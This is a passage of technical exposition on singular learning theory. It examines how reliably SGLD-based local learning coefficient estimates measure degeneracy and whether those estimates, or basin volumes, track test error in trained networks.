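In an example with loss w², ŵ = 0, n = 10,000, γ = 1 and η = 0.0001, nβ is about 1,086. At w = 0.03, the recorded loss is 0.0009. Multiplying the gradient, 0.06, by nβ gives 65.1, and the spring adds 0.03. The step lowers w by 0.0033 to about 0.0267, and the noise then shifts it by about 0.01 in either direction. Over a long run, the average loss is 0.000487. Multiplying this by nβ gives λ̂ = 0.529, compared with the true λ of 0.5.

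The excess comes from the step size, η. With η = 0.001 the estimate is 1.09, and with η = 0.002 each step overshoots by more than the last and the weight diverges. Very small steps make the estimate too low. With η = 0.000001, chains of 200 steps give an average of about 0.09 because they hardly leave the starting point.

The spring also changes the answer. This table shows what a perfect sampler would return for three losses at n = 10,000.

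| Loss | True λ | γ = 1 | γ = 10 | γ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w² | 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.498 | 0.478 |
| w⁴ | 0.25 | 0.247 | 0.226 | 0.099 |
| w⁴ + 0.001w² | 0.5 | 0.253 | 0.231 | 0.104 |

A stiff spring barely changes the estimate for the quadratic loss but cuts the estimate for w⁴ by more than half, because the spring provides more of the force holding the weight in place when the loss is flatter.

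### Tests on deep linear networks

Deep linear networks are the largest models whose learning coefficient is known from theory. Lau and colleagues generated random deep linear networks in six size classes, from about a thousand weights to about 100 million, and compared their estimates with the values from Aoyagi's formula. They tuned the settings separately for each class. The smallest networks needed 10,000 sampling steps, and the largest needed 50,000 with a step size 25 times smaller. Across 545 experiments the estimates followed the theoretical values closely, and they stayed accurate when sampling started from a solution found by SGD instead of the true weights. Some sampling chains diverged and gave no estimate.

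Furman and Lau (2024), in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, report the same kind of test along with two others. In a small ReLU network, SGLD agreed almost exactly with a slower method that uses the whole training set at every step and corrects for step-size errors. This shows that using small batches added little error there, but not that either method found the true λ, since both use the same formula. In the other test, they rescaled two adjacent ReLU layers by factors spanning eight orders of magnitude, and the estimate didn't change, but they had to give each layer its own step size, calculated from the rescaling factor they had applied. Ordinary SGLD would have needed impractically small steps. They add that the estimator's accuracy on nonlinear networks will remain unknown until mathematicians derive true values for them.

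Even an estimate that matches Aoyagi's formula could be too low. The formula gives the lowest λ anywhere in the minimum set, but the tests started from randomly generated minima, where the local coefficient can be higher.

Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, fixed this by constructing two types of minima whose own λ they could calculate. "Special" points are the most degenerate in the minimum set and lie where many of its parts intersect. "Generic" points are less degenerate on average, but calculating λ there is so laborious that Hitchcock and Hoogland had to stop at networks of about 10,000 weights. They ran five samplers for 50,000 steps each.

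Every sampler was accurate on average at some step size. But with plain SGLD, many chains diverged at the step sizes where the average error was near zero. RMSProp-SGLD and Adam-SGLD, variants that adapt each weight's step to the size of its recent gradients, worked over a wider range of settings in the larger networks. They also ranked networks by λ more reliably, which matters more than the exact values if you only want to compare networks.

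Hitchcock and Hoogland recommend RMSProp-SGLD partly because its failures are obvious. When its steps are too large, the estimates become absurd or the calculation fails. Plain SGLD can return a plausible but wrong estimate without warning, as it did for parts of a small language model.

Accuracy also depended on how degenerate the point was. Plain SGLD was accurate at generic points but underestimated the learning coefficient at the most degenerate ones, making them look more degenerate than they were. The two adaptive samplers overestimated it at generic points, for reasons that Hitchcock and Hoogland could not explain. A difference between two estimates can therefore come partly from the sampler.

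No theorem guarantees that local sampling with SGLD works for this purpose. Standard convergence proofs for SGLD assume that the gradient grows at most linearly with distance. The loss of a linear network with N layers is a polynomial of degree 2N, so the assumption fails for two or more layers. Hitchcock and Hoogland consider the success of local sampling an open theoretical problem.

### The degeneracy the tests leave out

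Deep linear networks contain only a mild kind of degeneracy. The local codimension of a point is the number of weights minus the dimension of the largest surface of minima through it. In any model, λ is at most half the local codimension, but Hitchcock and Hoogland note that in deep linear networks it is always exactly half. If you knew the set of minima, you could therefore find λ by halving the local codimension.

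Many earlier examples fall below this limit. The loss w⁴ has codimension 1 and λ = 1/4. Where three lines cross in a plane, the codimension is 1 and λ = 1/3. At the crossing in the network with two tanh units, the codimension is 3 and λ is 5/4 instead of 3/2. The benchmark contains no such cases, and Hitchcock and Hoogland warn readers to allow for this when applying the results to other models. The omission matters because the spring distorts these cases the most, as the table above shows.

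### What goes wrong in trained networks

λ is defined at a minimum of the population loss. A trained network is at best near a minimum of the training loss, and training of large models usually stops before reaching one. The estimator also measures flatness on the training set, so it counts a direction as degenerate if moving along it barely changes the training loss, even if it would change the loss on other data.

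If the trained network is still on a slope, sampled weights can have a lower loss than the starting point, and the estimate can be negative. Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, calculated the effect for a straight slope with gradient g. The estimator returns

−(nβ)²‖g‖²/γ

With nβ = 1,086 and γ = 1, a gradient of length 0.01 gives −118. A larger γ reduces the problem but also hides the geometry the estimator is supposed to measure. When γ is very large, the samples form a round Gaussian cloud and the estimate becomes nβ·Tr(H)/(2γ), where Tr(H) is the trace of the Hessian. This is an ordinary sharpness measure, and it changes when the weights are rescaled. For the two equivalent ReLU networks with traces of 2.5 and 50.02, a perfect sampler would return about 0.48 and 0.50 at γ = 100, but about 0.013 and 0.18 at γ = 100,000.

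*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) reports this dependence in practice. Repeated estimates for one trained model changed steadily with the logarithm of γ, at several step sizes. The paper concludes that estimates are hard to compare with theoretical values, and can be compared with each other only if the settings are identical. Settings vary widely between studies, and even within one. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) lists step sizes from 0.00001 to 0.003 for five experiments, tuned to keep the sampler stable.

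Using the same settings for every network is fairer, but the same step size can still suit one network and not another. Lau and colleagues advise checking that the recorded loss has stopped rising, because even a slow upward drift can mean the estimate is much too low. They also recommend calculating how often an exact sampler would have accepted the proposed steps, and choosing a step size that gives an average acceptance rate between 90% and 95%.

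Chains can still be too short for the flatter directions. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, Lau and colleagues used η = 0.0000002, γ = 1 and chains of about 3,000 steps. In a direction with curvature h, each step moves the chain a fraction (η/2)(nβh + γ) of the way to the centre. With 50,000 training images, nβ is about 4,600, so the chain has time to settle only in directions with a curvature above roughly 0.7. Flatter directions contribute less to the estimate than they would in a longer chain. The estimates can still reveal differences between networks, but those differences partly reflect how far the sampler travels in 3,000 steps.

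### Removing the noise from small batches

Small batches cause two errors. Their noisy gradients move the weights around more than the intended temperature does, which tends to raise the estimate of the learning coefficient. Their noisy losses also make it hard to measure the true loss at each sampled point. Cai's method deals with the second error.

Cai starts from a formula Imai published in 2019, which uses the variance of the losses instead of their average. Under the distribution of heights derived earlier, the variance of K is λ/(nβ)², so multiplying the variance of the loss by (nβ)² also gives λ. Adding a constant to every loss doesn't change the variance, so this formula needs no reference loss at ŵ. But batch noise adds to the variance, and multiplying by (nβ)² greatly magnifies that noise.

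Cai estimates the noise by evaluating each sampled weight setting on several separate batches. Differences between batches at the same weights can only be noise, so their spread gives the variance to subtract. Cai proves that the corrected variance is right on average for the weights the sampler visited, but the proof doesn't cover whether those were the right weights to visit.

Cai first tested the method on two losses with λ = 1/2, adding artificial noise and using nβ = 10,000.

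| Method | w² | w₁²w₂² |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss, true minimum known | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Average loss, measured from the lowest noisy loss | 11.0 | 11.0 |
| Variance, uncorrected | 6.8 | 6.7 |
| Variance, noise subtracted | 0.58 | 0.43 |

The correction removes nearly all of the error. The remaining difference for w₁²w₂² comes from the logarithm at the crossing. It is not a fault in the method, since exact integration with the same spring and temperature gives 0.42. With the spring centred on the crossing, the average-loss estimate would reach 0.49 only at an nβ of about 10⁴¹.

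Cai then followed five small ReLU networks through 100 epochs of training on MNIST digits, an epoch being one pass through the training set.

| Epoch | Average loss, measured from the current weights | Variance, uncorrected | Variance, noise subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3,161 | 3,084 | 1,385 |
| 40 | 253 | 801 | 180 |
| 100 | 373 | 559 | 228 |

At epoch 40, batch noise made up 77.5% of the uncorrected variance. Between epochs 40 and 100, the corrected estimate rose in all five networks, but noise hid this rise and the uncorrected estimate fell.

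The meaning of the rise is less clear. When Cai removed the part of the loss variation that a straight slope explains, the rise disappeared in 17 of 20 combinations of network and spring. At epoch 40, the corrected estimate grew from 65 to 840 as Cai made the sampled region eight times wider. Under the theory, the average and the variance both give λ, but at epoch 100 the average gave 373 and the variance gave 228 from the same samples. Cai therefore treats the result as a diagnostic at a stated scale, not as a measurement of λ.

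### Exact and finite-scale degeneracy

The exact λ describes the loss as the tolerance goes to zero, but estimates are based on the loss at heights of around λ̂/(nβ), which can be quite large. Lau and colleagues trained a ReLU network with 1.9 million weights on MNIST and got estimates of about 1,000. At their standard temperature, the sampled networks would have had an average loss about 0.18 above the trained network's, which means they typically gave the correct digit about 17% less probability.

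An estimate so far below half the number of weights does not establish a singularity, because a regular network could produce it too. Suppose the loss curved upwards in every one of the 1.9 million directions, with a curvature of 0.00002. The minimum would be an isolated point with an invertible Hessian, and λ would be about 930,000. With the γ of 100 that Lau and colleagues used, even a perfect sampler would return about 1,000, because the pull towards the minimum that γ controls would confine the weights much more tightly than the loss would.

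Even with a weak spring, the estimate can be far below the exact λ. The loss w⁴ + 0.001w² in the earlier table is regular, with λ = 0.5, but at n = 10,000 its estimate is almost the same as for w⁴. With γ = 1, the estimate is 0.29 at a million examples and reaches 0.498 only at ten billion. The quadratic term determines the exact λ, but it barely affects the loss at the heights a realistic dataset can resolve.

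The finite-scale number is more relevant for many purposes, because with n examples, the landscape at heights far below 1/n has little influence on what a Bayesian learner predicts. The estimates are also reproducible: Lau and colleagues trained a small transformer ten times and got very similar values. Entropy-SGD, an optimiser designed to seek regions of low local free energy, found solutions with lower estimates than ordinary SGD, as expected if the estimator works. Sampling is also feasible for much larger models, since each step takes about as much computation as a training step. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) sampled from the same kind of distribution around Gemma 2 9B, a language model with about nine billion weights, to estimate other quantities.

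Repeating the estimate at several temperatures, with a weak spring and enough steps, would give better evidence of a singular point. If λ̂ stayed well below half the number of weights as nβ increased manyfold, the loss would be degenerate down to the lowest height sampled. A small quadratic term could still dominate below that height, and no finite dataset can rule this out.

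## Do learning coefficients and basin volumes track test error?

Several experiments compare test accuracy with an estimate of the local learning coefficient (LLC), the value of λ near one trained network. Networks with lower estimates often do better on new data. But these networks usually differ in other ways, so the correlation doesn't show that degeneracy is the reason they do better.

### Training settings that change both

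Lau and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and varied one setting at a time. They tried five learning rates from 0.005 to 0.2, seven batch sizes from 16 to 1,024, and ten values of momentum from 0 to 0.9. (Momentum carries part of each weight update into the next.) They ran every configuration with five random seeds and kept the sampler's settings the same within each set of runs. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all led to lower LLC estimates and higher test accuracy.

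Most of the networks were indistinguishable by training loss, which was nearly zero, but the LLC estimates separated them. This is the strongest point in the measure's favour.

The training settings could still be driving both quantities. Every network in the learning-rate runs took 30,000 steps. If steps are small, 30,000 steps at a rate of 0.2 take a network about as far as 1.2 million steps at 0.005. The networks with high learning rates may therefore have been further along in training and made more confident predictions. Momentum has a similar effect, because a value of 0.9 makes each gradient move the weights about ten times as far in total.

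Networks with losses near zero can still differ greatly in confidence, which affects LLC estimates as it does relative flatness. With two classes, the loss is 0.0067 if the correct class's score is ahead by 5, and 0.000045 if it is ahead by 10. Both look like zero on a graph, but the curvature with respect to the score difference differs by a factor of almost 150. Doubling the last-layer weights would turn the first network into the second, which would leave test accuracy the same but generally lower the LLC estimate.

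The batch-size runs are harder to explain this way. Each network trained for 100,000 steps at the same learning rate, so the networks with batches of 16 made 32 passes through the training images and those with batches of 1,024 made 2,048. The small-batch networks had lower estimates and higher accuracy despite making far fewer passes. Gradient noise is a more likely cause, but it could improve accuracy through a mechanism that doesn't involve degeneracy.

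Lau and colleagues also added an L2 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the squared weights. The estimates were again lower when the penalty was stronger. This is weaker evidence, because the sampler used the loss without the penalty. The penalty keeps the trained weights at a point where that loss still slopes, which makes the estimate too low.

A better test would compare networks whose training differs only in the random seed. Trends in sharpness across training methods can reverse within a single method, and the same could happen with the LLC.

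### A coefficient that falls during grokking

Grokking, in which a network starts to generalise long after it has memorised its training examples, allows a closer comparison. Training accuracy is already near 100% when test accuracy begins to rise, so a better fit to the training labels can't explain the rise.

Most of these experiments use modular addition, in which the network adds two whole numbers and gives the remainder after division by a prime p. With p = 53, the answer to 30 + 40 is 17. In a 2023 hackathon project, Nina Panickssery and Dmitry Vaintrob found that the LLC of networks that generalise on this task grows linearly with p, according to *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*.

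Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues carried out a larger study in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*. They trained on 40% of the 2,809 possible sums for p = 53, or about 1,124. Their network had one hidden layer of 1,024 units, with squaring as the activation function. They trained it from 100 random seeds and estimated the LLC from the training sums alone.

The networks soon fitted the training sums but did badly on the remaining sums for a long time. The LLC peaked during this delay, then fell as accuracy on the remaining sums rose sharply, while training accuracy hardly changed. Cullen and colleagues saw similar curves when they varied p, the width of the network, the learning rate and the weight decay, and note that Panickssery and Vaintrob had reported similar results.

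This is good evidence that the LLC changes when a network moves from memorising to generalising, but the LLC is a weaker guide to how well a given network will perform. Because the LLC rises and then falls, a network can have the same estimate before the peak, when its accuracy is poor, and after it, when its accuracy is much better. To judge accuracy from the estimate, you would also need to know which side of the peak the network was on.

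The trace of the Hessian followed almost the same path through the transition, partly because of how Cullen and colleagues sampled. They ran each chain for 700 steps, too few for it to settle in directions with curvature below about 0.8, and in those directions the estimate behaves much like an average curvature.

The two measures separated only after accuracy had levelled off, when there was no further change in accuracy for either to predict. The LLC continued to fall towards a plateau, while the trace began to rise. Cullen and colleagues suggest that weight decay was simplifying the network while making its remaining active directions steeper. This would affect the measures differently because a quadratic direction adds at most ½ to the LLC, however steep it is, but adds its whole curvature to the trace.

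Cullen and colleagues also found that higher learning rates gave less severe grokking and lower LLC peaks. They measured severity as the average gap between training and validation accuracy over the whole run, counting only runs that eventually reached 95% validation accuracy. But a higher learning rate makes training faster, which by itself shortens the delay and lowers this average. If a gap of 90 percentage points lasts for half of a run, the severity is 0.45. If training goes ten times as fast and the run stays the same length, the severity is 0.045, whatever the shape of the landscape. Cullen and colleagues call the link to singular learning theory interpretive and do not claim to have derived it.

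### Why the formulas do not predict the fall

Cullen and colleagues also derived formulas for λ in this kind of network. For p = 53 and K = 1,024 hidden units, the formulas give the following values.

| Solution | Weights that can vary | Formula for λ | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorising, with the first layer frozen | 54,272 | At most pK/2 | At most 27,136 |
| Generic solution, with both layers trained | 162,816 | K(3p − 1)/2 | 80,896 |

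The estimates of λ fell during grokking, whereas λ would at least triple if the first row were the state before grokking and the second the state after it.

The rows describe different models. Early in training, the output layer can fit the training sums while the first layer barely moves, so the proof of the first formula treats the first layer as fixed and counts only the 53 × 1,024 output weights. The LLC estimator moves the weights in both layers, so its result for a memorising network includes directions that this formula leaves out.

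The second formula is for a generic solution, one with no special relationships between its units. Each unit has 106 incoming and 53 outgoing weights, and rescaling makes one direction redundant, leaving 158. With 1,024 units, λ is half of 158 × 1,024, or 80,896. Cullen and colleagues call this a reference value and say a trained network may effectively use fewer distinct units. By their formula, λ would drop below 27,136 only if the network used 343 units or fewer, and they don't show that it does.

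The generic value is also too high for modular addition. It assumes that every change in the function changes its outputs on the data, but there are only 2,809 possible sums with 53 outputs each. The loss can therefore curve upwards in at most 148,877 directions, which limits the value to half that number, about 74,400. On the 1,124 training sums, the limit is about 29,800. To predict the fall, a calculation would have to compare a memorising and a generalising solution on the same data, with both layers free to vary.

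Cullen and colleagues tested the second formula by checking how the final LLC depends on p and K. It increased linearly with both, as predicted. But the upper limit for memorising, pK/2, is also linear in both, so a linear trend fits both formulas. Their slopes differ by a factor of about three, but this difference is hard to test because the LLC estimates for a single network varied by orders of magnitude with the sampler's settings.

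The effect of width matters more for the heuristic. The final LLC grew roughly in proportion to the number of hidden units, but networks of every width eventually generalised, and the wider ones were no worse at addition. The LLC therefore can't rank networks of different widths by test error. Cullen and colleagues conclude that the wider networks are not just the small solution with spare units attached. This counts against the idea that a large network behaves like a small one whenever a small one would be enough.

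### Time to grok, and a low-λ memoriser

If training moves towards lower free energy, the size of the drop might help predict how long grokking takes. Lakkapragada tested this with 500 networks trained on modular addition, also with p = 53 and 40% of the sums used for training. For the 168 networks that grokked, Lakkapragada estimated the LLC before and after the transition and compared the change in free energy with the logarithm of the time between the two points.

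The relationship was weak, with a low R². Lakkapragada considers the negative slope consistent with the hypothesis, but the paper's formula gives a positive slope if the temperature is positive. A second experiment used 60 small networks of the kind in which Chen and colleagues found polygon solutions. The sign of the slope in that experiment depended on the method used to detect the transitions, and Lakkapragada treats the result as inconclusive.

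A weak relationship is not surprising, because the hypothesis borrows from a rule in chemistry that the time a reaction takes depends on the height of the energy barrier, not on the total drop in energy. Two networks could have the same total drop in free energy but take very different times to cross their barriers. Lakkapragada lists a way of measuring the barriers as future work.

Lakkapragada estimated the LLC only for networks that grokked. The other 332 networks might have been more informative. If those that only memorised had ended with higher LLCs than those that grokked, the result would have supported the practical form of the heuristic.

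Lakkapragada also mentions an unpublished comparison on a task with a sine-wave pattern. A wide ReLU network that memorised the data had a lower LLC than a linear model built from sines and cosines, which generalised. Lakkapragada gives no numbers, so this is only an anecdote, but the result is plausible. A linear model with 20 independent coefficients has λ = 10, while a wide ReLU network can have thousands of weights that barely affect its fit to a small training set. The LLC depends on how a model maps weights to functions, so it is a poor way to compare different kinds of model.

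### Why the coefficient can rise as a model improves

The LLC often rises as a language model improves during training, as it did in the Pythia models. Cullen and colleagues describe how Hoogland and colleagues (2025) linked changes in the LLC of small transformers to the appearance of new language abilities. A model that has learned more has more weights that need precise values. Lakkapragada showed the same effect in a controlled experiment by training autoencoders, networks that compress their input and then reconstruct it, on datasets that varied in different numbers of dimensions. The estimated LLC increased almost perfectly linearly with the number of dimensions the network had to reproduce (R² = 0.998).

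A lower LLC is therefore an advantage only among networks with the same loss. Suppose an early checkpoint of a language model has a population loss of 4.0 and λ = 1,000, and a later one has a loss of 3.5 and λ = 10,000. With a million independent examples, the formula for each region gives expected losses on new data of 4.0 + 0.001 and 3.5 + 0.01, so the later checkpoint is far better despite having ten times the λ.

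By the same arithmetic, a difference in λ can change which of two solutions has the lower expected loss only if their population losses differ by less than the difference in λ divided by n, the number of training examples. With 50,000 training images and a difference of 100 in λ, the losses must differ by less than 0.002.

Experimenters usually match training loss instead, because they can't observe the population loss directly. Cullen and colleagues also state the condition in terms of comparable training loss. Matching training loss prevents experimenters from preferring an untrained network because its λ is low, but it doesn't make the theorem apply to two networks that have both fitted their training data perfectly. A memorising network and a generalising one can both have almost no training loss while their population losses differ by 1 or more. That difference is much larger than the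 λ/n term, and the theorem can't be used to calculate it from λ. If the LLC predicts test error in such cases, there must be another reason, such as a link between degeneracy and the simplicity of the function.

### Networks trained to generalise badly

To test whether basin volume tracks test error, Huang and colleagues, in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, "poisoned" networks by also training them to give wrong answers on extra examples. These networks still fitted the original training data but failed on new data, and their basins were much smaller than those of normal networks. The tests used street-number photographs and a toy dataset of points on a spiral, according to *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (Fan, Sandlund and Ko, 2025).

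Scherlis and Belrose applied the idea to a larger image network, a ConvNeXt with 3.4 million weights, on CIFAR-10. They measured the region in which the network's predictions stay almost the same, with an average Kullback–Leibler divergence below 0.01. To find its size, they searched along random directions from the trained weights for the distance r at which the divergence reached 0.01. With N weights, the volume is proportional to the average of r^N. They also weighted each part of the region by how likely random initialisation was to land there, so that directions with no effect on the output would not make the volume infinite.

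With 3.4 million weights, making a region 1% wider in every direction multiplies its volume by about 10^14,700. The longest distance in a sample therefore determines almost all of the average, and a sample of a few hundred random directions will nearly always miss those with the longest distances. Scherlis and Belrose reduced this error by sampling more often from directions that appeared flat from the optimiser's records, but they still don't know how close their estimates are to the true volumes.

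By the end of training, the poisoned network had a smaller volume than the clean one, with or without this correction. Earlier, its volume was larger, the opposite of the expected order. Until about 30,000 steps, the poisoning mainly hindered training, and the poisoned network had a higher loss on all the datasets. Its volume was larger because less trained networks have larger volumes, just as they tend to have lower LLCs. The order reversed at about the time the poisoned network began to overfit.

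Poisoning also makes a network store wrong answers as well as right ones, so the network's smaller volume may reflect this extra content rather than poor generalisation as such. An ordinary network that generalises badly has no second set of labels to store.

This experiment also doesn't test the learning coefficient. Scherlis and Belrose found that the volume shrank roughly as the tolerance raised to the power N/2, the rate for a regular model. They suggest that this is because they measured changes in predictions instead of loss, or because weighting by the initial distribution cuts off the flat directions. Using random directions probably contributes too. A random line almost always runs partly along some curved direction, so r is proportional to the square root of the tolerance, and r^N then gives the power N/2 even where the true λ is much lower. The difference they found between the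 two networks is in volume at one tolerance, not in λ.

### Good minima that are sharp

Fan and colleagues first confirmed the poisoning result on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Adding mislabelled images equal to about 3% of the training set was enough to shrink the basin noticeably, except in some CIFAR-10 runs. They then asked what happens when the extra images have correct labels.

They trained networks on different amounts of data and measured every basin using only the smallest dataset, which all the networks fitted. For MNIST this was 60 images, or 0.1% of the full training set. They defined a network's basin as the set of points reachable from its parameters in a straight line along which the loss on those images stays below 0.1. The table shows the test accuracies of networks trained on the smallest and largest datasets.

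| Network and data | Test accuracy, trained on 0.1% | Test accuracy, trained on 100% |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 67.5% | 97.7% |
| Convolutional, MNIST | 70.5% | 99.1% |
| Fully connected, CIFAR-10 | 19.7% | 52.8% |
| Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 23.0% | 75.5% |

On the small dataset, the networks trained on 0.1% of the images had the largest basins but were far less accurate. The more accurate networks were in sharp minima of the same loss landscape. Fan and colleagues found the same ordering when they changed the loss threshold, and most other ways of summarising the distances to the edge of the basin also gave this ordering for MNIST and CIFAR-10.

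Part of the difference may come from confidence, since a network trained only on those 60 images can fit them very closely, so its loss has further to rise before it reaches 0.1. The main reason is that each additional training example rules out some weight settings, so a network that fits 60,000 examples needs more precise weights than one that fits 60. Correct labels shrink a basin less than the same number of wrong labels do, but both shrink it. A small basin therefore shows that a network has learned a lot of information, but not whether that information helps on new data.

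This refutes the claim that, among all the weight settings that fit a training set, those in larger basins generalise better. It leaves open whether the claim holds for networks that training on that set would find. The accurate networks had trained on thousands of extra images, and no run on 60 images came near them. Fan and colleagues take this as support for the volume hypothesis, because training on the small dataset reached the large basins but not the small ones.

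The pattern was less regular for modular arithmetic and the spiral dataset, where networks trained on larger datasets sometimes had smaller basins than networks trained on even more data. Fan and colleagues point out that many small basins with similar test error could still have a large combined volume.

They also measured basin volume during grokking, using modular arithmetic with p = 97 and about a third of the examples for training. Between 500 and 5,000 epochs, the training loss hardly changed and test accuracy rose dramatically, but the volume shrank steadily. Longer training on MNIST changed neither volume nor accuracy much, so longer training alone does not explain the shrinkage.

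This seems to conflict with the falling LLC that Cullen and colleagues found. Both results can be right, because a basin with a lower λ can still have a smaller volume at a given tolerance. The studies also used different primes, networks and sampling methods. Measuring both quantities in the same networks would show which of these differences matters. Until someone does, it is unsafe to call the generalising solution in grokking simply the "flatter" or "broader" one.

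### Ranking networks trained on the same data

Comparisons that keep the dataset fixed are the most relevant for choosing between trained networks, and Fan and colleagues made several. When they varied the batch size on a fixed number of MNIST images, larger batches gave smaller basins and lower test accuracy, consistent with Keskar and colleagues' results. Sharpness-aware minimisation gave larger basins and slightly higher accuracy. As with ResNet-18, a training setting changed both basin size and accuracy in these comparisons.

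Fan and colleagues then kept the training settings fixed too and varied only the random starting weights, using 50 seeds, with 1,000 and 11,000 MNIST images and with 50 and 800 points from the spiral dataset. The relationship between volume and test accuracy was noisy and depended on the task and the amount of data, though it looked strong for MNIST with 11,000 images. It was generally clearer where the seeds differed more in accuracy, which makes sense because there is little to rank when all the networks are almost equally good. They suggest that flatness matters most when the dataset is large enough to resemble the true distribution but small enough that some runs still do better than others.

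This is close to a fair test of ranking by volume, although Fan and colleagues used only 50 random directions per network and did not match the training losses exactly. The equivalent test for the LLC would be to train many networks in the same way to the same loss, rank them by LLC, and compare that ranking with their test errors. None of the LLC experiments by Lau, Cullen, Lakkapragada and their colleagues does this.

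Lau and colleagues had much of the data needed to test whether the LLC tracks test error, but they didn't relate the two. Their comparison of ordinary SGD with Entropy-SGD included 80 training runs on the same MNIST images. The LLC estimates varied very little between runs with the same optimiser. If that is typical, sampling noise could easily hide any differences in LLC between networks trained in the same way.
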